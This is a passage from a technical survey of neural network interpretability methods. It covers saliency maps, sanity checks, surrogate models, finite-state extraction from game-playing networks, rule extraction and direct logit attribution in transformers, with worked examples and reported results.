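For example, an "elephant" score might draw on a trunk unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, a grass unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and a stripe unit with an activation of 5 and a weight of −1. The trunk unit's product is 6 and the grass unit's is 2, so they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit, and the stripe unit receives none. Each unit passes its share down in the same way. The researcher can stop at any layer and add up the credit at each position to get a heat map.

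The grass unit may feed many classes, so its credit doesn't reveal much about elephants in particular. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a contrastive version. They create a "not elephant" class by reversing the signs of the final weights. This class gives all its credit to the stripe unit. They subtract this credit from the credit for "elephant", pass the difference down, and keep the positive part at the end. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map picked out the elephant much better.

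Their main test was the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on the named object. The table gives the results for GoogLeNet on the PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures. The difficult pictures are those with a small named object and at least one other kind of object.

| Method | Hits, all pictures | Hits, difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Always point at the centre | 69.5% | 42.6% |
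| Derivatives at the pixels | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3% | 60.4% |
| Contrastive version | 85.1% | 72.3% |

Always pointing at the centre scores well because photographers tend to put objects there, so the difficult pictures are the better test. The contrastive version does much better on both. But its error rate in drawing a box around the main object was 57.0%, against 38.7% for the ordinary version, because it usually marks only the most distinctive part. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the pointing game again, so that a method could also score by rejecting a class that wasn't in the picture. Grad-CAM then beat contrastive excitation backpropagation by 70.6% to 60.3%. The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the test, and each team had a reason to favour its own test.

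Zhang and colleagues acknowledge Adobe, the NSF and Nvidia, and no DARPA award.

### Ranking hidden units over a set of pictures

A heat map explains one picture at a time. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, instead look for the hidden units that matter across a whole set of pictures. They define a unit's influence as the average derivative of the score with respect to that unit:

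influence of unit j = average of ∂y/∂zⱼ over the chosen pictures

Here zⱼ is the unit's activation. If the derivatives on three pictures of chainsaws are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the unit's influence on "chainsaw" is their average, 0.5. If the set has only one picture, the influence is the ordinary derivative.

The researcher also chooses what y is. To find out what separates two classes, y can be the difference between their scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible". With that choice, the most influential feature map in one layer of VGG-16 usually responded to the part of the picture showing the car's top, which is a sensible feature for telling the two apart.

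For their main test, Leino and colleagues took a fully connected layer of 4,096 units in VGG-16, kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class, and set the others to zero. They measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network recognised, and compared it with the recall from keeping the most active units instead.

| Class | Whole network | Units kept by influence | Units kept by activation |
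|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best results came from less than a quarter of the layer's units, and as few as 1% of them could match the whole network. When units were ranked by activation, it took at least half of them to do that. This is good evidence that a very active unit may have little to do with the answer.

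The improvement over the whole network is harder to interpret. Zeroing the other units presumably weakened the rival classes, which would make the network more likely to answer "chainsaw". That should also have produced false alarms, but the researchers report none for any class. The whole network produced none either, which suggests that the test contained few pictures easily confused with the class.

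Leino and colleagues also prove that their measure, the average derivative, is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. One is that in a plain weighted sum, an input's influence must equal its weight. Another is that influence must depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen pictures, since its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. This second condition avoids the unnatural activations that are a problem in ablation, although the team's own test then sets most of a layer to zero.

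*How Important Is a Neuron?* objects that these scores need not add up to the change in the network's output from a baseline. Leino and colleagues reply that scores have to add up when they divide credit, but influence measures sensitivity. That answers the objection but limits what the ranking can show. For example, over a set of striped pictures, the two saturated stripe units from the first section would both have an influence of zero.

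The work came from Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua. It acknowledges the NSF and an agreement with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, without naming a programme.

### Reconstructing what a layer has kept

A layer discards some of the picture, and the discarded part can't affect the answer unless a connection skips the layer. In *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018), Du, Liu and colleagues at Texas A&M look for the part that a late layer has kept.

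They blend the picture with a blurred copy of itself, using a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel:

blend = mask × picture + (1 − mask) × blurred picture

They then search for a mask that keeps the layer's activations as close as possible to those for the original picture, with a penalty that favours simple masks. If blurring the sky doesn't change the activations, the mask can exclude the sky. The search uses derivatives to adjust the mask at each step.

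A mask for a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 50,176 values, and adjusting them separately tends to produce speckled masks that exploit quirks of the network. Du and colleagues therefore build the mask from the layer's feature maps, which leaves only 512 weights to adjust for VGG-19. The resulting masks are smoother, but this is partly because of how they are built, and isn't evidence that the network uses whole objects.

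The mask described so far shows what the layer kept, regardless of the network's answer. In a picture with an elephant and a zebra, it marked both animals. A second search adjusts the weights so that the probability of a given class is high when only the masked part is sharp, and low when only the rest is sharp. This produced separate masks for the elephant and the zebra, even though the network gave "elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" only 0.2%.

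The researchers measured how the choice of layer affected the masks, using the error rate for boxes on ImageNet pictures.

| Layer of VGG-19 supplying the feature maps | Grid | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 14 × 14 | 54.0% |
| Third convolutional layer of the last block | 14 × 14 | 49.2% |
| Fourth convolutional layer of the last block | 14 × 14 | 38.2% |
| Fifth pooling layer | 7 × 7 | 43.7% |

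A pooling layer shrinks each feature map by keeping only the highest activation in each small square. The errors of two neighbouring convolutional layers with the same grid differ by 11 points, so anyone reading a map made from one of them needs to know which layer it came from. Du and colleagues used the layer with the lowest error. Their method then had a lower error than pixel derivatives (41.7%) and CAM (48.1%), but a higher error than a separate network trained to draw masks (36.9%).

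In the pointing game, they scored 54.7%, about the same as Grad-CAM's 55.0%. Always pointing at the centre scored 48.3%, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, reported 69.5% for the same method on the same test pictures. The margin may explain part of the gap. Either way, pointing scores from different papers can't be compared.

The paper acknowledges the NSF and DARPA grant N66001-17-2-4031. It doesn't name a programme, but XAI is likely, because Texas A&M was leading an XAI team at the time.

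### A heat map without opening the network

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) draw heat maps without using derivatives, activations or weights. They cover random parts of the picture, run each version through the network, and record the class probability. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the versions in which that pixel was visible.

Each cover starts as a 7-by-7 grid in which every cell has an even chance of being open. The researchers enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the picture, because sharp edges could mislead the network, and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 covers per picture for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

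Suppose a picture has two regions, a dog and a lawn. The probability of "dog" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the dog, 0.1 with only the lawn and 0 with neither. RISE averages the probabilities for the cases where a region is visible, so the dog's importance is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the lawn's is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, although revealing the lawn adds only 0.1 whether or not the dog is visible. RISE values are therefore useful only for comparing regions of one picture, and don't measure how much each region contributes.

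Petsiuk and colleagues criticise the pointing game for rewarding maps that agree with people. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct map will mark the road, which counts as a miss. They propose two tests that need no human labels. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, and if the map is good, the network's probability for the class should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The table shows the average probability over each test for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

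| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

DARPA cited LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in its 2016 call. RISE also beat both on VGG-16. These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than the pointing game does, but they favour RISE because they score a map by hiding and revealing pixels, much as RISE does to build its map. Partly hidden pictures can also mislead a network. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon.

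RISE is slow because it runs the network thousands of times for each picture, but like model induction, it needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The paper acknowledges the XAI programme.

Heat maps from the other methods can't contain much information about the hidden layers if this method produces equally good maps without looking inside the network. Grad-CAM uses the activations of hundreds of units, but its output is only a set of places in the picture.

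### Randomising the weights

A convincing heat map might not depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers and checking whether the heat maps changed. They did this in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. If a method explains what the network learned, its map should look very different after the weights are replaced.

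| Method | What happened to its maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the pixels | Changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Passed |
| Derivative × pixel value, and integrated gradients | Kept the outline of the object, but lost the pattern of positive and negative values | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed | Failed |

Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map for finer detail. Selvaraju and colleagues had found it slightly more faithful than plain Grad-CAM (0.261 against 0.254) in their test with covered patches, so a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and fail another.

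In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, even though the network had not learned to recognise zeros.

The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a network of one random filter. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, but it changes at an edge, so the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are. Multiplying the derivative by the pixel value also reveals the shape of a handwritten digit, even when the derivatives are random, because the black background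 has a value of zero and so its product is always zero.

These results rule out guided backpropagation as an explanation of what a network has learned. They are less decisive for the methods in between, because the outcome depends on how the maps are compared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, and notes that some maps that looked very similar still differed on some measures. Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps stayed about as close to the originals on a measure of structural similarity as those of the two methods that failed.

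The test can also be too harsh. If a picture shows one digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so similar maps from a trained and a ruined network are weak evidence against the method. Adebayo and colleagues note that a network with random weights already represents pictures in a useful way because of how its layers are arranged. A map that stays similar after the weights are randomized might show something real about that arrangement, though not about what the network learned.

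A method can pass the test without being faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would produce new speckle.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test RISE, guided feature inversion or influence-directed explanations. RISE should pass their test, since it builds its maps entirely from the network's answers. Guided feature inversion is less likely to pass, because it builds its masks from feature maps, and even random filters can preserve an object's outline.

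Researchers still use the test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer-based image classifier, and reports that randomising the weights changed the heat maps a great deal. That is encouraging for HiT, but the model's own designers ran the check, and it doesn't settle the argument about the older methods.

### Where the evidence is, and what the network made of it

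Even a faithful heat map doesn't show what the network computed from the region it marks. Grad-CAM sums the weighted feature maps, so the result doesn't show which units contributed. In the 2-by-2 example, the 0.5 at top left came from an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5. A different unit with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1 would have given the same 0.5. If one unit responds to stripes and the other to the outline of a leg, the network relies on different features in the two cases, but the heat maps are identical.

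Zhang and colleagues give an example from a network trained to tag photographs, in which the map for "father" highlighted mostly the child. They suggest that the network closely associates fathers with the presence of a child, which is plausible. But the map would look the same if the network had responded to the child's size or clothes, or to the way someone was holding the child.

A Grad-CAM map can also fail to explain a mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 answered "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. It also means that Grad-CAM can produce a neat map for "cat" even when the network gives "cat" almost no probability, and that map doesn't explain why the network answered "airliner".

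Heat maps are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it was right on 82% of a set of test pictures that was more balanced than the training set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair, so the researchers suspected that the network was using gender. To check, they counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, and its accuracy rose to 90%.

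## Replacing hidden layers with a model people can read

Heat maps don't make a network's computation any easier to read. Several university teams tried to replace the hidden layers with something a person could follow, such as a few features, a diagram or a set of rules. Some trained an ordinary network first and then fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its activations or outputs. Others tried to build networks whose hidden layers were readable from the start.

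### Five features in place of 4,096 units

Oregon State's XAI team planned to attach an explanation network to each network that makes decisions. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, tested this on image classifiers. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a small extra network on one of its fully connected layers, which has 4,096 units. The extra network compresses the 4,096 activations into five numbers, E₁ to E₅, and uses a weighted sum of them to imitate the classifier's score for one class:

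score ≈ v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + v₃E₃ + v₄E₄ + v₅E₅

Each class needs its own explanation network. For a picture of a European goldfinch, one feature contributed 63.1 to the score and another 15.2. The researchers used contrastive excitation backpropagation to draw a heat map for each feature, and interpreted the two maps as showing golden feathers and a red forehead.

A single feature that copied the score would imitate the classifier perfectly but explain nothing. To prevent this, the loss minimized during training has three main terms, plus the usual penalties on large weights.

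- **Faithfulness** is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the classifier's real score.
- **Reconstruction** measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the layer's 4,096 activations from the five features. A unit with an average squared error of Q adds log(1 + qQ) to this term, where q is a setting. If q is 1, an error of 100 costs less than seven times as much as an error of 1. Training can therefore give up on units that have nothing to do with the class and concentrate on rebuilding the others.
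- **Overlap** measures how similar each pair of features is across the training pictures, so that the five don't repeat one another.

To measure faithfulness, Qi and colleagues replaced the classifier's real score for a class with the explanation network's imitation of it and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. With 200 species of bird, the answer stayed the same on 99.99% of test pictures. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test for each species used eight to ten pictures of that species and 2,000 of others. An explanation network that always gave the species a very low score would change hardly any answers except on those few pictures, and would still reach about 99.5%. The average error in the score, 0.17, is better evidence because it is tiny compared with contributions such as 63.1.

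In tests on ten kinds of room, where about a fifth of the pictures showed the room in question, 94.79% of answers stayed the same. With a compressor trained only to rebuild the layer, without using the classifier's scores, 88.42% stayed the same.

The team also hid the parts of each picture where the five heat maps were weak, used a program to fill the gaps by guessing from the surroundings, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy on 30 species fell from 88.0% to 84.3%. It fell to 67.4% when they kept only the areas highlighted by a single excitation-backpropagation map for the class. Five maps may leave more of the bird visible than one, which would explain part of the difference.

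Selecting individual units worked much worse than mixing them. Even with an average of 232 units per species, the error in the score was about 1.0. The evidence for a species is apparently spread over too many units in this layer for a short list of them to replace it.

The five features are less specific than names like "red forehead" suggest. The researchers divided each picture into 15 bird parts and a background, and measured how widely each feature's heat map spread over them. On average, the maps were as spread out as one covering about seven of the 16 regions evenly, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms in their calculation.

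Gunning and Aha describe a simpler surrogate from Texas A&M, called mimic learning. A deep network makes the predictions, and a shallow model, such as a small decision tree, learns to imitate them. The shallow model can learn more from the network's probabilities than from the original labels, because "70% cat, 30% dog" contains more information than "cat". Gunning and Aha call the system's performance competitive but give no figures. A shallow model trained only on the network's answers can usefully summarise the network's behaviour, but it gives no information about any particular layer.

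### Turning a network's memory into a diagram

A network that plays a video game may need information from earlier in the game. A recurrent network stores this information in a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and these numbers are as hard to read as any other hidden layer. Koul, Fern and Greydanus converted such networks into finite-state machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). A finite-state machine is always in one of a limited number of states, each with its own action, and each new observation moves it to the next state. People can draw the states as circles and the moves between them as arrows.

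1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each screen.
2. Train two autoencoders, one to compress the memory and one to compress the features. The units in the compressed layer can only take the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that its memory and its view of the screen have to pass through them. If it now plays worse, train it to match the original network's action probabilities.
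4. Play the game again. Treat each distinct set of compressed memory values as a state and each distinct set of compressed features as an observation, and record which state follows which.
5. Merge states with a standard algorithm that looks for the smallest equivalent machine.

With 64 three-valued units, the compressed memory could represent about 3.4 × 10³⁰ states. In Pong, only about 380 occurred, and merging reduced them to three or four. The table gives results for six Atari games, with ranges where results differed among the four autoencoder sizes.

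| Game | Original score | Score of the machine | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In four games, the machine played as well or nearly as well as the network. In Breakout, it scored about half as much because it never pressed the fire button, which a player must do to continue after clearing the first board. The autoencoders had reconstructed this rare moment poorly, so the lower score seems to come from a gap in their training and may not be an unavoidable result of making the model readable.

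The diagrams suggested how each network played. In the Pong machine, the next state depends only on the current screen, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network did not need its memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation, so it ignores the screen and repeats a fixed loop of actions. However, nobody had named the machines' observations. The Pong diagram has 10 to 12 of them, and people still can't read how the convolutional layers assign each screen to one.

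The team also tried the method on small artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. They recovered that machine in 11 of 12 runs on one family of tasks. The paper acknowledges a DARPA contract but does not name a programme.

### What merging hid

Some of the same researchers later found that step 5 had obscured how the networks played. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues kept the large machines and simplified only the drawings, for example by drawing a long run of unbranching states as a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next step depends on what is on the screen.

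In Boxing, one full machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it played a fixed sequence of moves. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points. Both versions scored 100. Koul and colleagues had concluded from merged machines that their own Boxing network used both its memory and the screen.

The contradiction probably comes from gaps in the recorded play. A machine built from recordings contains only the transitions that occurred, and these games play out identically whenever the player makes the same moves. A state may therefore have a recorded transition for only one screen. The merging algorithm can fill in the missing transitions in any way, so it can reduce a long fixed sequence to a few states that seem to react to the screen.

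One of the Pong machines did have a decision point, which led to one of three loops of moves. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare two nearly identical screens that led to different loops, with one screen as the baseline for the other. The resulting map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which a good player might be expected to watch, but the ball's position differed only slightly between the screens, because the game starts it in a different place in odd and even rounds. When the team forced the machine to take the same loop every time, it still scored 21.

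They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature determines the driver's choice even though it has no bearing on which route is better. An ordinary heat map could have convinced a viewer that the network was tracking the ball in order to hit it.

The team could remove every decision point in all seven Atari games they studied without lowering the score. This proves that a player could get these scores without looking at the screen, but not that the original networks ignored it. Danesh and colleagues say the pruned machines are not meant to be equivalent to the originals. Observations mattered much more in Lunar Lander, a task with random variation, where pruning one machine removed only 11 of its 195 decision points and still lowered the score from 180.4 to 172.2. When the researchers added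 randomness to Atari games, the machines were hard to analyse and consisted mostly of states that appeared in only one run.

The paper acknowledges the XAI programme and another DARPA programme, CAML.

### Rules for every layer

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) presents a method for converting a network into a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can run. Many earlier methods wrote rules linking inputs directly to outputs, but this one writes rules for each hidden layer. Los Alamos National Laboratory and the NSF supported the work, and the paper lists no DARPA award.

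Their example network has two inputs and two hidden layers. It should output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The method works backwards from the output.

1. Record the activations in the last hidden layer and fit a decision tree that uses them to predict the answer. The tree finds that the answer is 0 when a certain unit is at or below −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
2. Fit another tree to the layer before, to find out when that condition holds. It holds when one of the earlier units is either at or below 0.223 or above 0.746.
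3. Fit trees to the inputs in the same way. The earlier unit is at or below 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 when both are 1.

A reader can follow this chain in either direction. If the inputs are equal, the unit in the first hidden layer is very low or very high, the unit in the second is low, and the answer is 0.

The main tests used artificial data in which each example has ten numbers and only two of them determine the answer. In a harder version, three do. The table gives the accuracy of the best network designs and of the rules extracted from them.

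| | Two numbers matter | Three numbers matter |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 95.1–96.3% | 90.3–92.3% |
| Extracted rules | 92.6–94.0% | 80.7–83.4% |
| Decision tree fitted directly to the data | 84.4% | 52.3% |

The extracted rules were much more accurate than an ordinary decision tree, so the hidden layers evidently contributed something the tree could not produce alone. But on the harder task, the rules were eight to ten points less accurate than the networks, even though only three numbers were relevant.

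Trieu and Son measure faithfulness by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, which can miss a lot of disagreement. If a network is right 96.3% of the time and its rules 94.0%, their answers could differ in as few as 2.3% of cases or as many as 9.7%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. The method also fits its top rules to the correct labels in the training data instead of the network's answers, so where the network is wrong, the rules are trained to give a different answer.

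The rules can also suggest which hidden units matter. In a network with 128 hidden units, only a few had a large role in the rules, so Trieu and Son trained a network with ten. The smaller network was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the larger one. Ten units are evidently enough for this task, but the other 118 could still have been affecting the original network's outputs.

Trieu and Son write that the program grows in proportion to the network, so a person might find it hard to inspect. They suggest using it mainly for analysis, such as finding important inputs or explaining single answers. They also want to reduce the computation required, perhaps by grouping hidden units, and leave convolutional networks to future work. The method is far from being able to handle the image classifiers of 2017, and even further from handling a current language model.

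### Agreeing for different reasons

The stripe units in the first section showed that two networks can give all the same answers and still work differently. The same is true of a network and its surrogate. For example, the two Boxing machines came from the same network and had the same score, but only one reacted to the screen.

One response is to require the surrogate to match the network's hidden activations as well as its outputs. Qi and colleagues require their five features to help rebuild the hidden layer, and Trieu and Son's rules have to match activations in every layer. This rules out some false explanations, but a layer can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. The idle stripe detector h₃ from the first section has the same activation as h₁ on every image, so a program that fits decision trees could write an equally accurate rule using h₃ instead of h₁.

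Koul and colleagues also reply that earlier extraction methods produced a separate approximation of a network, while theirs inserts the compressed layers into the network itself. If people go on to use the modified network, its compressed memory is part of the computation. The change didn't lower the score in Pong, but it cut the score in Breakout by about half. DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and clarity therefore appeared in some of these games and not in others. However, the merged diagram comes from a later step, and the Boxing result shows how misleading that step can be.

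A stricter test would be to intervene on both models. To test a rule that a hidden unit above 0.746 leads to the answer 0, a researcher could force the unit above that value in the real network and see whether the answer changes to 0. Forcing h₃ up or down would have no effect, which would show that a rule about it is false. As with other interventions, backup units could compensate for the change, and the forced activations might be unnatural.

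### One object part per filter

At UCLA, researchers worked on the problem that a single filter often responds to several parts of an object. A filter's feature map for a horse might have one peak at the head and another at the neck. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, give each such pattern its own node in a graph. (The first author is Quanshi Zhang, who is not the Zhang of excitation backpropagation.)

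The method uses position to distinguish parts from noise, without anyone having to label the parts. This works because the parts of an object tend to keep the same arrangement. The method starts with the highest of the chosen layers and works down. Suppose a node in a higher layer locates a horse's head, and a filter in the layer below usually has a peak 20 pixels above that point. The method creates a node for this peak, perhaps an ear, and links it to the head. In a new picture, it looks for the ear around the point 20 pixels above the head, and the probability it assigns to each location falls off in a bell curve around that point. It treats peaks that fit no node as noise.

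The researchers tested the nodes by measuring how much each node's distance from a bird's labelled head, back and tail varied between pictures. In VGG-16, the variation was 6.4% of the picture's diagonal for the nodes and 14.0% for the original filters. The nodes had an advantage because the method had chosen them for their stable positions, though it had not used the labelled points. The nodes also helped find birds' heads after only three labelled examples, with an average error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best competing method.

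The graph doesn't replace any part of the network, so it leaves accuracy unchanged but also doesn't show which parts led to a particular answer. A survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), describes the graph as a compression of the feature maps, but it is still very large. Zhang and colleagues used four VGG-16 layers with 512 filters each and allowed 40 nodes per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, or about 61,000 nodes in total. To keep their drawing clear, they show 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' links.

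UCLA's interpretable convolutional networks, from 2018, avoid the need to untangle filters afterwards by training each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to one part. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, describe the extra loss that does this. A 14-by-14 feature map has 196 positions, so the loss allows 197 patterns: a single peak at one of the positions, or no activity at all if the part is missing. For each filter, it is

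loss = −(mutual information between the feature maps and the patterns)

Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which pattern it matches. A map with one clear peak matches one pattern well, while a map with several equal peaks matches several, so it reveals less and the loss is higher. Training therefore pushes each filter towards a map with a single peak.

The extra loss is based on the assumption that textures repeat across a picture while an object part appears once. This is often true, but the loss would penalise a filter that correctly fired on both of an animal's eyes. A single peak also doesn't guarantee that a filter has found a part people would recognise. And because the extra loss changes the network's weights, an explanation of the new network may not apply to an ordinary network trained for the same task.

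Zhang and colleagues then build a decision tree to summarise how such a network uses its filters. The layers after the last convolutional one consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. For a given picture, some ReLUs let their input through and the others output zero, so the whole calculation reduces to one weighted sum:

y = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is an activation, each g is the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, and b is a constant for that picture. The researchers simplify this to one activation and one weight per filter, so the result is approximate. Once people have matched the filters to parts, an explanation can include each filter's contribution, such as 2.32% for a head filter and 0.72% for a feet filter.

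The tree starts with a separate branch for every picture of the class. The method repeatedly merges two branches whose pictures have similar weights, and stops when merging no longer improves the tree. Branches near the top represent common patterns, such as relying on the head for standing birds and on the wings for flying ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their tree reflects the network more directly than surrogates that imitate its answers, because the tree's numbers come from the network's own derivatives. This is a fair answer to the objection that a surrogate can give the same answers for different reasons, but an exact calculation can still be misleading. For the two stripe units in the first section, both derivatives are zero on a striped image, so the equation becomes y = 0 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ + 1. Neither unit appears to have contributed, because the whole output is attributed to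 the constant.

Song-Chun Zhu co-wrote the graph paper, and Gunning and Aha thank him as the principal investigator of UCLA's XAI team. DARPA funding is therefore plausible, but it isn't certain because Gunning and Aha don't cite either of these papers.

### Answering a question in named steps

Berkeley's XAI team worked on module networks, which answer questions about pictures in named steps. To answer "What colour is the thing to the left of the ball?", the network might first find the ball, then shift its attention to the left, and then name a colour. One part of the system chooses the steps from the wording of the question, and a small network carries out each step. The first two steps produce grids that mark places in the picture and that people can view. If the grid for "find the ball" marks a lamp, the mistake happened in the first step.

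These grids look like heat maps but are better evidence of how the network reaches its answer. Grad-CAM computes its map after the network has answered, whereas a module network passes the grid to the next step of its calculation. A researcher could move the marked area by hand and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

The names of the steps are less reliable. The designers chose them, and if training rewards only correct final answers, the step called "find the ball" may learn to mark something else that leads to the right answer. Later steps can also use the picture itself, so the grid may not contain everything they depend on. Danesh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about game-playing networks with built-in attention. Such a network calculates its attention from the whole screen and its memory, so viewers can't be sure that only the highlighted area mattered.

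Gunning and Aha cite a 2017 paper by Ronghang Hu and colleagues for module networks but don't compare the design's accuracy with that of ordinary networks. SRI's team also listed module networks among its methods.

### Explanations written by a second network

The Berkeley team trained additional networks to justify answers in words. These networks learn from justifications written by people, who explained why an answer is right without knowing how any network reached it. An additional network may receive some activations from the network that produced the answer, but it is trained to write sentences that resemble what people wrote.

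Suppose one classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, and another by the dry grass they usually stand on. A separate network that writes explanations could produce "because it has black and white stripes" for both. To tell the classifiers apart, a researcher could edit the stripes out of the picture and leave the grass. If a classifier still labelled the picture "zebra", the stripes were not necessary for that label, even though the explanation cited them.

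Adding a second network doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since the first can stay unchanged. But it requires people who can explain the right answers, and Qi and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train on human descriptions. They wanted a method that would still work when a network had learned to do something that no person was an expert in.

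## Splitting a language model's answer into a sum over its layers

The surrogates in the previous section imitate a network with a simpler model. Researchers can partly explain a transformer, the design behind current language models, from its own arithmetic. In an image network such as VGG-16, each layer's output replaces the one before it. With three layers, the score is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and no part of it comes from f₁ alone. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, and the model computes its answer from the final total. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) credits this view of transformers to Nelson Elhage and colleagues.

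Some image networks also add layers' outputs together. But the original ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, so its final score is not a plain sum.

### Deriving the sum

A language model reads a prompt and gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. (Models really work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) The model first turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds the outputs of two components to each list. Attention brings in information from other words in the prompt, and a feedforward block processes each word's list separately.

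Call the starting list h₀, the attention output a and the feedforward output m. In a model with three layers, the running total for the last word of the prompt is:

h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

h₂ = h₁ + a₂ + m₂

h₃ = h₂ + a₃ + m₃

Substituting each line into the next gives:

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

To score a candidate word, the model multiplies each number in the final total by a weight for that word and adds up the products. Because the total is the sum of the input and each layer's output, the weights can be applied to each of these separately, which splits the word's score into one term for the input and one for each layer. This split ignores a rescaling step that the model performs just before applying the weights.

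Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the running total contains only two numbers, the score for "Paris" and the score for "Rome". The table tracks the gap between the two scores, leaving out the rescaling.

| | Added to the running total | Contribution to the gap | Gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer one | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
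| Layer two | (1.5, −0.3) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Layer three | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The model scores "Paris" 2.0 higher than the alternative, and most of that difference comes from layer two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation direct logit attribution; a logit is a word's score. Researchers can divide the terms further because attention's output is itself a sum over several parts called heads.

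The gap is more useful than the score for "Paris" alone. A layer that added 5 to both scores would seem to contribute a lot to "Paris", but it would not affect the choice between the two words.

### The rescaling step

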